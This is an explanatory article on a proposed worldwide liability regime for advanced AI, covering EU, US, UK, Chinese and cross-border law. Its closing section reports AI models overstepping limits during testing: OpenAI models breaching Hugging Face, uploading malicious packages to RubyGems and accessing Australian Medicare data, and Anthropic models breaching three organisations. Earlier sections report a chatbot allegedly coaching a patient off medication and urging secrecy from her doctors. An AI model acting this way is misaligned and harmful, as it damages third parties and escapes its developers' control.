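# A globally mandated liability regime for advanced AI research, production and deployment

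## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

A globally mandated liability regime for advanced AI would require those who research, build and deploy AI systems in every country to pay for the harm these systems cause. A liability regime is a set of rules that determine who must pay for a harm, under what conditions, up to what amount and by what procedure.

Suppose a company in the United States trains a language model and publishes it. A firm in Malaysia builds the model into a chatbot that advises on medicines, and sells subscriptions abroad. A clinic in Kenya subscribes, a nurse follows a wrong answer about a dose, and several patients suffer kidney damage. The American company is the developer, the Malaysian firm the deployer and the clinic the user. The patients neither made the system nor contracted to use it, so their injury is a third-party harm. *Unbounded Harms,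 Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a similar chain that ends one step earlier, with an American model inside a Southeast Asian medical chatbot. It finds the deployer's responsibility at home relatively clear but the foreign developer's legally unsettled. The Kenyan patients would be in an even weaker position, because they would have to find a court that will hear them, learn which country's law applies and hope that a defendant abroad has the money to compensate them.

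The proposal would change the patients' position in four ways. It creates a duty to pay, so they have a claim even though they have no contract with either company. It specifies who pays, so they do not have to work out which link in the chain failed. It guarantees the money, through insurance that the companies must hold by law or through a fund. And it applies in every country, so a developer gains nothing by moving training runs or assets to a place with weaker rules.

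### Terms and aims

Much of the argument over the duty to pay is about when it should apply. Under negligence, the patients must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, for example that the Malaysian firm never tested its chatbot on drug doses. Under strict liability, they must prove only the damage and its cause, and the defendant is liable even if it was careful. In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson gives the usual examples: the law holds drivers to a negligence standard, but holds people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers strictly liable, because nobody can easily judge how much care is enough for an unfamiliar activity.

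Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The claimant has to show the defect and the resulting harm, but generally doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. With AI, the defect can be hard to show. In 2024 the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, a group within the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, published a discussion paper called *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle*. It describes a supply chain of data providers, model developers, software companies, practitioners and end users, in which flaws at different points can combine. The Kenyan patients might know that the answer was wrong and still be unable to show what was defective or who was responsible for it.

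Victims who win a claim gain little if the company cannot pay. With liability insurance, a company pays a regular premium and the insurer pays valid claims up to the policy's limit. Insurance is compulsory when the law forbids an activity without it, as most countries' laws do for driving. A compensation fund, raised by levy or tax, pays victims directly. It can help when the company responsible was uninsured or cannot be identified.

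The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a draft law attached, opens with two purposes of liability. It lets an injured person recover compensation, and it gives everyone else a financial reason to avoid causing harm, or at least to count the risk of paying for it among their costs. Lawyers call the second purpose deterrence. In discussing insurance, the Parliament mentions a third purpose, spreading losses, so that a sum that would ruin one patient becomes a small charge on thousands of policyholders. These purposes can conflict. A tax-funded compensation scheme would compensate patients and spread the loss very widely, but it would give the developer no reason to test more carefully. A flat insurance premium, the same for careful and careless firms, has the same fault to a lesser degree.

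### From robots to frontier models

The worldwide proposal has no single authoritative text. Its parts come from different authors, several of whom were writing about a single country or a different technology, and the earliest official version concerned robots. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a law on civil liability for robots. It recommended compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance, but while car insurance covers the acts and failures of drivers, the robot scheme would have to take account of everyone in the chain of production and use. A fund would pay where there was no insurance cover.

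The Parliament did not choose between strict liability and a "risk management approach", under which the person best able to minimise a risk is liable for it. It asked the Commission to consider whether there should be one fund for all autonomous robots or one for each category, whether contributors should pay once or periodically, and whether companies that paid into a fund should have limited liability in return. It also asked the Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause, but elsewhere in the resolution it stated that, for the present, responsibility must lie with a human. It added that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be, a principle that bears on today's developers.

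Insurers objected on the day of the vote. According to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017), Nicolas Jeanmart of the trade association Insurance Europe was particularly concerned about a blanket compulsory scheme for robot producers.

Three years later the European Parliament adopted a resolution containing a complete draft regulation, by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Under the draft, the operator of an AI system on an official list of high-risk uses would be strictly liable, even if it had been diligent or the system had acted autonomously. Only force majeure, an overwhelming outside event, would excuse it. For all other systems liability would depend on fault, but the law would presume fault unless the operator disproved it. The Parliament now thought legal personality for AI unnecessary.

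The European Parliament's draft defined two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. In the case above, the clinic would probably be the frontend operator and the Malaysian firm the backend operator. They would be jointly and severally liable, so the patients could recover the whole compensation from either, and the two would settle their shares between themselves. The American developer, which published its model but played no part in running it, fits neither definition well, so the patients would have to pursue it under product liability.

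Both kinds of operator of a high-risk system had to carry insurance, and the draft capped their liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious immaterial harm that led to a provable economic loss. Each cap applied to the total owed to all victims of a single operation of a system. If one operation injured ten people and each had losses of €1 million, the operator would owe €2 million in total and each victim would receive €200,000. The Parliament offered little to cover losses above the caps. It rejected a publicly funded EU scheme as a way to fill gaps in insurance, and only encouraged member states to set up temporary funds after accidents whose cost far exceeded the caps.

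This draft had three of the four parts of the present proposal: a duty to pay, a named payer and a small amount of guaranteed money. But it applied only to harm on EU territory, so it would not have helped patients in Kenya. Producers outside the EU would have had to appoint a representative inside it to answer inquiries. The draft never became law. The Commission later proposed a narrower AI Liability Directive, which, according to Tran, was not adopted either.

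After that, the idea's proponents were mainly people worried about much larger accidents. In 2023, during a debate about pausing the development of highly capable AI, Hanson proposed strict liability with punitive damages for incidents that come close to a "foom", a very rapid growth in an AI system's power. Peter McCluskey replied in *foom liability* that the most ambitious laboratories worldwide should have to insure against damages of roughly $10 billion to $100 billion. The law professor Gabriel Weil, interviewed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), argued for punitive damages, saying that ordinary damages cannot deal with disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In 2024 Cristian Trout proposed a scheme modelled on nuclear power, in which developers bear strict liability for catastrophic accidents and insure against it. In November 2025 the *Financial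 Times* reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had called for AI firms to be required to buy nuclear-style insurance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has put its own version into a model bill.

McCluskey's proposal is unusual in this group because it is "worldwide". *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), for example, makes recommendations for the United States alone, and a legislature could adopt them all without consulting another government. It recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain applications, wider punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes, and possibly lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

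In 2024, the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence argued for coordination between countries. It said common principles would stop companies from seeking out lenient jurisdictions and would protect people in poorer countries that lack the means to regulate AI comprehensively on their own. It did not endorse any particular law.

### Tran's argument about borders

Ha-Chi Tran, of the London School of Economics and Political Science, published the most developed account of the cross-border problem in January 2026. Tran argues that governments and researchers have put most of their effort into prevention, through audits, impact assessments and the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act. Prevention depends on foreseeing what a system will do, but a system that changes with retraining and use will sometimes behave unexpectedly, so some harm will still occur. The law that deals with that harm is almost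 entirely national. When the developer, deployer and victim are in different countries, each country's legal system can address only part of the problem. If the harm is large enough, no single state can regulate it, judge it or compensate for it.

Tran's examples range from the small to the catastrophic. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but even this narrow dispute raised questions about which court had jurisdiction and which law applied. The catastrophic examples are military systems that start or escalate a conflict on their own.

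Tran expects such harms to become more frequent and more severe because of how the industry works. Many products are built on one foundation model (a general model that other firms adapt), so an error in it can affect all of them. Firms collect data, train models and sell services in different places. Some states can inspect what they import and others cannot, and failures in the second group spill over into the first. This reasoning is plausible, but Tran infers the trend from the industry's structure and offers no count of cross-border incidents. The one real dispute in the paper never produced a judgment. Later events lend the forecast some support. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that concern had risen because AI models had hacked into websites, including public ones.

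To find out which arrangements might work, Tran sorts risks by their complexity and by how long a response must run, a scheme he or she credits to Louis W. Pauly. Complexity here seems to mean how hard it is to identify the victims and measure their losses, which would explain why a nuclear accident counts as low in complexity.

| Kind of risk | Example outside AI | AI counterpart | Who tends to bear the cost |
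|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity, short response | Ordinary accidents with identifiable victims | Financial loss from a chatbot's false statements | Private insurers, under state regulation |
| Low complexity, long response | Accidents at nuclear power stations | None given | Private insurers up to a ceiling, then the state |
| High complexity, short response | Global financial crises | Errors in AI-assisted nuclear command; attacks on critical infrastructure | Governments and international bodies, improvising |
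| High complexity, long response | Environmental degradation | Biased algorithms that shape social norms; slow damage to public knowledge | Often nobody, since each party waits for the others |

Private insurance works best in the first row, where insurers are already piloting policies for chatbot errors. It works less well across borders, because countries differ in what they compensate, how well their courts function and how large their insurance markets are, so two people with the same injury may fare very differently. In the third row, governments tend to put their own interests first, though Tran thinks a sufficiently alarming emergency could push them into binding cooperation. AI complicates this because it belongs in every row. A single model can give a patient bad advice and also help someone attack a power grid, and a scheme built for the first event would be useless for the second.

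Tran then considers tools from vaccine compensation, financial rescues and nuclear law, and finds a drawback in each. Strict liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it may discourage innovation and may be unfair when companies could not have foreseen the harm. Collective funds suit harms that are diffuse or slow to appear, but someone has to finance them. Channelling, which directs all claims to one named party, reduces litigation but may leave a start-up liable for more than it can pay. Rivalry between the United States and China makes it harder for states to share risk.

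Tran objects to backing a compensation fund with public money. A state that asks its population to accept a new vaccine in a pandemic has good reason to compensate the few people the vaccine injures. But commercial firms drive most AI development, and a state-backed fund could let them keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. Tran would make exceptions where a government is deeply involved, for instance as a development partner or as the body deploying the system.

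Tran calls the paper conceptual and diagnostic and does not prescribe an institution, citing the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement. Tran predicts only that workable arrangements will combine several layers: strict liability, pooled funds, channelling for selected cases and international sharing of risk. That is probably the honest position given how little agreement there is. But a government could not vote on the paper's conclusions, because Tran does not say who would run a fund, how much money it would hold or which incidents would qualify.

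### Where governments stand

As of late November 2026, no government is known to have adopted a global liability regime for AI, and no formal negotiations are known to have begun. International talks concentrate on prevention. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries to begin with safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements. He was speaking at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Goldberg explained beforehand that its organisers did not intend to negotiate formal rules. Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have gone further, proposing mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* does not list compensation among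 their proposals.

The United States opposes even international controls meant to prevent harm from AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that President Trump told the assembly in September that his country would have no part in what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology. The United States would presumably also reject a treaty that made American developers pay foreign victims.

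Interest in liability is easier to find at national level and among small states. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) includes "Liability and redress" among ten gaps in the rules on AI. In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked about an AI agent hacking a bank on the island, a case much like that of the Kenyan patients. According to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*, she said she supported holding the laboratory behind the model accountable.

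## Can people harmed by AI get compensation under today's law?

Some people harmed by AI can get compensation, depending on where they live and what they have lost. People in the European Union are about to gain a right to compensation for injuries from defective AI products without proving that anyone was careless. In the United States, a growing number of families are suing chatbot companies, but the courts have barely begun to decide what those companies owe. Many victims elsewhere would have to sue a company on another continent under general rules that predate AI.

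### What a claimant has to prove

The Kenyan patients described earlier suffered kidney damage after a nurse followed a chatbot's advice on a dose. To win a negligence case, they would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused their injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. In a product liability case, they would have to prove a defect instead of carelessness. In either case, they would then have to get the defendant to pay.

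The clinic clearly owes a duty to its own patients, but the American developer has never dealt with them. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says American law has not settled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give.

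Carelessness is hard to prove because the developer holds most of the evidence. The patients have only the chatbot's answer and their medical records, while the company has the test results, the list of known errors and the emails about whether to release the model. Even with those documents, a judge would need to know what a careful developer does, and the norms of reasonable safety practice are still emerging, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes do without the technical detail. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a judge may infer fault from that alone. That reasoning would help the patients if the chatbot had recommended a hundred times the normal dose. It would help less if the advice suited most people and harmed only those with weak kidneys, because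 someone would then have to examine what the system should have asked.

Each company can dispute causation by blaming someone else. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, took his own life. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that Adam's misuse or unauthorised or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. In the Kenyan case, the developer could argue it never meant its model for medical use, and the Malaysian firm could argue the nurse should have checked the dose.

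A claimant may decide to sue only one of several possible defendants. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a New York suit, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, in which a woman alleges that a chatbot altered photographs to show her in sexually explicit images. She sued the tool's maker and did not name the users who typed the prompts. She therefore doesn't have to track down strangers on the internet, but the company can still argue that those users harmed her.

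Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If a clinic used such an AI and a patient was harmed, the terms would not normally remove the patient's claim, because the patient never agreed to them. But if the clinic paid compensation, the terms could prevent it from recovering any of that money from the provider.

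### The European Union's new product liability law

Suppose the clinic were in Munich, and the Malaysian firm released its chatbot in Europe on 10 December 2026. The patients could then rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It covers products that reach the EU market, or enter service there, after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products released on the 9th under neither the new law nor the old one, until the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved the date back by a day. Older products stay under the 1985 law that the directive replaces. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two systems will run side by side for about ten years.

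The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product. Its preamble, in the text published in September 2024, includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud, and classes the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so e-books and bare source code are not covered. The Malaysian firm might argue that a wrong dose is only wrong information, like a misprint in a textbook. The patients would answer that the defective product is the system that generated the dose. The patients' reading seems better, since the preamble names AI systems as products, but no court has yet ruled on the question.

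The Malaysian firm would be liable as the manufacturer of the chatbot. If the fault lay in the American developer's model, the developer would also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and the patients could recover the whole loss from either company. But if the developer had given the model away as open-source software, outside any commercial activity, the law would exempt the developer, and the Malaysian firm would have to pay for harm caused by the model's faults. A company also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's involvement and then markets it. This rule may cover firms that retrain someone else's model.

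Both companies are outside the EU. For such cases, the European Parliament and Council made the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable as well, and, where neither exists, the company that stores and dispatches the goods. This works for physical goods, but if a clinic subscribes to a cloud service directly from a firm in Malaysia, there may be no importer or warehouse company for its patients to sue. Unless the firm has appointed a representative in the EU, the patients would have to sue it abroad.

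The biggest improvement for claimants is better access to evidence. Once the patients present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The judge must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets, but can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

The patients must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although the court will presume some of this for them. It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that sort of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the patients have established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of that kind of defect. With complex technology, if the patients still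 face excessive difficulty after disclosure but can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Claimants will probably still need an expert to persuade the judge that a defect is likely, but a company can no longer win simply by withholding its records.

Under this law, only human beings can claim compensation, and only for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (except property used exclusively for work) and the destruction of data not used professionally. Compensation covers the resulting costs, such as medical bills and lost income. People cannot claim for purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination alone. A company therefore gets nothing under this law if an AI agent wrecks its servers, nor does a job applicant if a biased model rejects them.

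Under the directive, neither a contract nor national law may limit what the company owes to those who qualify. The European Parliament's 2020 draft would have capped compensation for death and injury at €2 million. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the directive also removes the old €500 threshold for property claims. But manufacturers need not carry insurance. If the liable company is insolvent, the directive allows but does not require governments to pay victims through a compensation scheme, preferably without public money.

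Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. They lose the right to sue ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years after if an injury was slow to appear.

A manufacturer owes nothing if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence would probably protect a developer whose model does damage during training or testing. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release, unless the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. What it owes is not reduced if an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage, but it may be reduced if the claimant was also at fault.

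AI developers will probably rely most on the defence that the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A developer could argue, for example, that nobody could have found a flaw that appears only after a rare sequence of prompts. The defence fails if the flaw was discoverable, even if the company did not look for it. The test also covers the period during which the manufacturer controls the product, so a firm that keeps updating its chatbot probably cannot escape liability just by showing that a flaw was undiscoverable at launch. The European Parliament and Council let member states keep existing rules that exclude this defence, and add new ones for specific categories of product if they are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government could try to use that power to make AI developers pay for failures that nobody could have foreseen.

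All of this depends on national legislation. A directive requires governments to change their law by a deadline, here 9 December 2026, and a claimant generally cannot use it directly against a company before they do. Germany published its act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from outsiders to the case, such as software suppliers. These outsiders may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and the court will not presume a defect if they fail to disclose. The Munich patients would therefore do better to sue the American developer than to sue someone else and seek documents from the developer as an outsider.

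Other countries were late. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a post on a small-business blog. In late October, Legal 500 described Spain as at an early stage.

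### Claims that still need proof of fault

People whose losses fall outside the directive must use other national rules, which often require them to prove fault. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made that easier. It contained common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over damage caused by AI (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). The rejected job applicant would still have had to prove fault, but the proposal would probably have helped the applicant obtain the records needed to do so. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

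The European Parliament debated on 22 October 2026 whether to revive the idea. The Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development, which the product directive hardly touches. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But a fine under the AI Act goes to the authorities and does not compensate the victim.

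Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree that Italy adopted on its own, in force since 30 September 2026, covering claims for damage caused by the use of an AI system. A court can order a company to hand over system logs, risk-management files and information about human oversight. If the company refuses without good reason, the judge may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. When a claim involves a breach of the AI Act, the law presumes that the breach caused the damage. Consumers can sue where they live and claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer up to the policy's limit. If they ask for details of that insurance, they must receive them within 30 days.

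The decree does not create strict liability, and part of it will have little effect at first. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so until then there are fewer duties to breach. The same delay also limits the product directive's presumption about broken safety rules.

Judges can also extend older law to AI without new legislation. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. If the ruling stands, it will help people who suffer losses that the product directive doesn't cover, such as damage to their reputation. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a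 summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

Schneier thinks the ruling could be devastating for the search summaries. He applies an error rate of about 10 per cent to more than five trillion searches a year to estimate 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high if many searches produce no summary, as seems likely. He accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but even a small share of harmful ones could lead to many claims.

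### The United States

American courts have long held manufacturers of physical goods strictly liable for defects, but they have disagreed about whether to treat software the same way. In an early chatbot ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed Megan Garcia to pursue product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI, but not over the ideas it expressed. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after using the app. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case never reached a verdict.

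OpenAI now faces about a dozen suits over deaths and psychological harm, by Axios' count. One that resembles the Kenyan case concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule that cut her dose to zero in about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

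To show that the product was defective, their lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to build one for prescriptions. They point to OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user asks but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. OpenAI has pointed out that Wan used a model it has since discontinued, and it had not yet answered in court when the report appeared. None of the suits against OpenAI is known to have produced a ruling on liability.

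The Trump administration prefers to leave AI safety to lawsuits of this kind. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, consider existing liability law more effective than new rules. On 9 October 2026 the president's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they did not.

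Several lawyers doubt that existing law can do so much. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts consider AI socially useful, so claimants would have to prove negligence in testing, release or monitoring. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better safeguards, as it has in computer security. In Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Paul Ohm of Georgetown University is more hopeful about civil claims, because judges can adapt old tort principles to new situations. But he warned senators that laws against hacking often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

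Two bills in Congress would change current law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would let individuals, groups and attorneys general sue AI developers in federal court over defective design, failure to warn and breach of express warranty. It would also make deployers liable if they misuse a system and harm someone. Stone still described it as a proposal in February 2026, and it is not known to have advanced since.

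The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced on 1 October 2026, covers only hacking. As the news site MeriTalk describes it, people who knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. This seems stricter on developers than the version Hawley outlined in the *Washington Post* two days earlier. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that version referred to corporations that design agents "in a reckless fashion", and recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A company that carelessly overlooked the risk might therefore be liable under the bill but not under the earlier version.

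Democrats published two further plans on 7 October. A House member's draft would make it easier for victims to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these measures is known to have become law by early December 2026. The two Senate bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

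### Britain and China

Britain may follow the EU. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the country's strict liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due in late 2027, so any change in the law is some way off.

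China's Civil Code, in force since January 2021, contains both fault liability and product liability. Article 1165 makes people pay for harm they cause through fault. Article 1202 makes producers pay for harm from defective products, with no mention of fault, and Article 1203 lets the victim claim from the producer or the seller. A person harmed by a chatbot would therefore want a court to treat it as a product rather than a service, but these articles do not settle which it is.

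### When the company is in another country

None of these reforms gives the Kenyan patients a claim in Kenya. They could sue in the developer's home courts, as some foreign families have done. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports a suit in San Francisco by the parents of a boy who died in April 2026, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes one by a Canadian mother, also in a Californian state court. Suing there helps claimants because the court has power over a company based in the state, American procedure gives them wide access to the other side's documents, and those who win can collect from nearby assets.

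The developer may ask the court to dismiss the case because it belongs in another country. In 1986 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims of Indians injured by the gas leak at Bhopal for this reason, sending the litigation back to India. The patients, their records and the nurse are in Kenya, so the developer would have a reasonable argument. The patients would reply that the evidence about the model is in America.

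If the case stays in California, the judge must decide which country's law applies. Many legal systems start with the law of the place where the injury occurred. For defective products, EU rules usually apply the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. A California court weighs the interests of the places involved and might well choose Kenyan law, in which case the patients would be suing in California under the same law they have at home.

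They could instead sue in Kenya, if a Kenyan court accepts jurisdiction over companies with no office there. The American developer might not appear, and a judgment against it would be worth little until a court in a country where it has assets agreed to enforce it. In the United States, state law mainly governs enforcement. Courts there often enforce foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign court lacked a proper basis for jurisdiction over the defendant. A developer that only published a model would argue that the Kenyan court had no such basis. The United States has signed but is not known to have ratified the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which requires its members to enforce many of each other's civil judgments.

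The patients' lawyer might well advise them to sue the clinic instead of either company, because it is in Kenya, it owed them a duty, and its nurse acted on the answer. But the clinic is likely to have much less money than either company, and it did not build the system that gave the wrong dose.

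## What would the regime cover in research, production and deployment?

A worldwide regime would have to address AI systems that nobody has bought. Product liability law generally applies once a company sells or releases a product, but in 2026 several AI models broke into other organisations' computers while their developers were still training or testing them. The regime's drafters would have to decide which stages of a model's life to cover and which losses to count.

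### Research

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it gave no figure for the cost of the clean-up.

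Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that the intruder was a group of its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing. It later added that the models had also used four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI joined the investigation and gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its models for defensive work, but did not announce any payment.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted OpenAI to publish complete records of what the models had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for people building security tools, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026). *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither, and no later agreement has come to light. Delangue did not ask for damages, and he told CNN, according to a Russian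 account of the interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers.

On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group relies on California's anti-hacking law. The group also cites AB 316, a state law that stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The group seeks no damages and Hugging Face is not a party, so even a complete victory would not pay for the clean-up.

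In May, OpenAI agents uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code for programmers. The maintainers closed new registrations for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site but described their tasks as benign. Dickinson Wright mentions reports of attempted hacks of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and of more than 16,500 scans against the United Nations.

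OpenAI made its fullest apology in Australia, where one of its unreleased models accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. OpenAI said the model had reached no personal health records. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, without any known offer of money. He also accepted that Australian officials might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

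Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had looked for intrusions into Australian government systems and found none.

The victims' costs remain largely unknown, but OpenAI has disclosed one of its own. Information Age reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its records for others. That is over US$15 million a month, none of which compensates victims. In September, OpenAI also committed US$1 billion to cyberdefence, which may prevent future breaches but does not compensate anyone for past ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion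 to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the commitment as tools, training and technical help, initially for operators of essential services in the United States.

A rule that applied only once a product was placed on the market would miss most of these incidents. OpenAI described the more capable model in the Hugging Face breach as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The EU product directive's defence for unreleased products would probably apply to that model, and American product liability applies to those who sell or distribute products. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government could claim under the directive in any case, because it compensates only individuals, not organisations.

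Senator Hawley has argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The Hugging Face breach he cited is an awkward example because the damage came from an internal test, not from a product OpenAI had sold. The bill he announced with Senator Murphy avoids this problem by covering whoever runs an agent as well as its developer. A worldwide regime could likewise attach liability to training or running a model.

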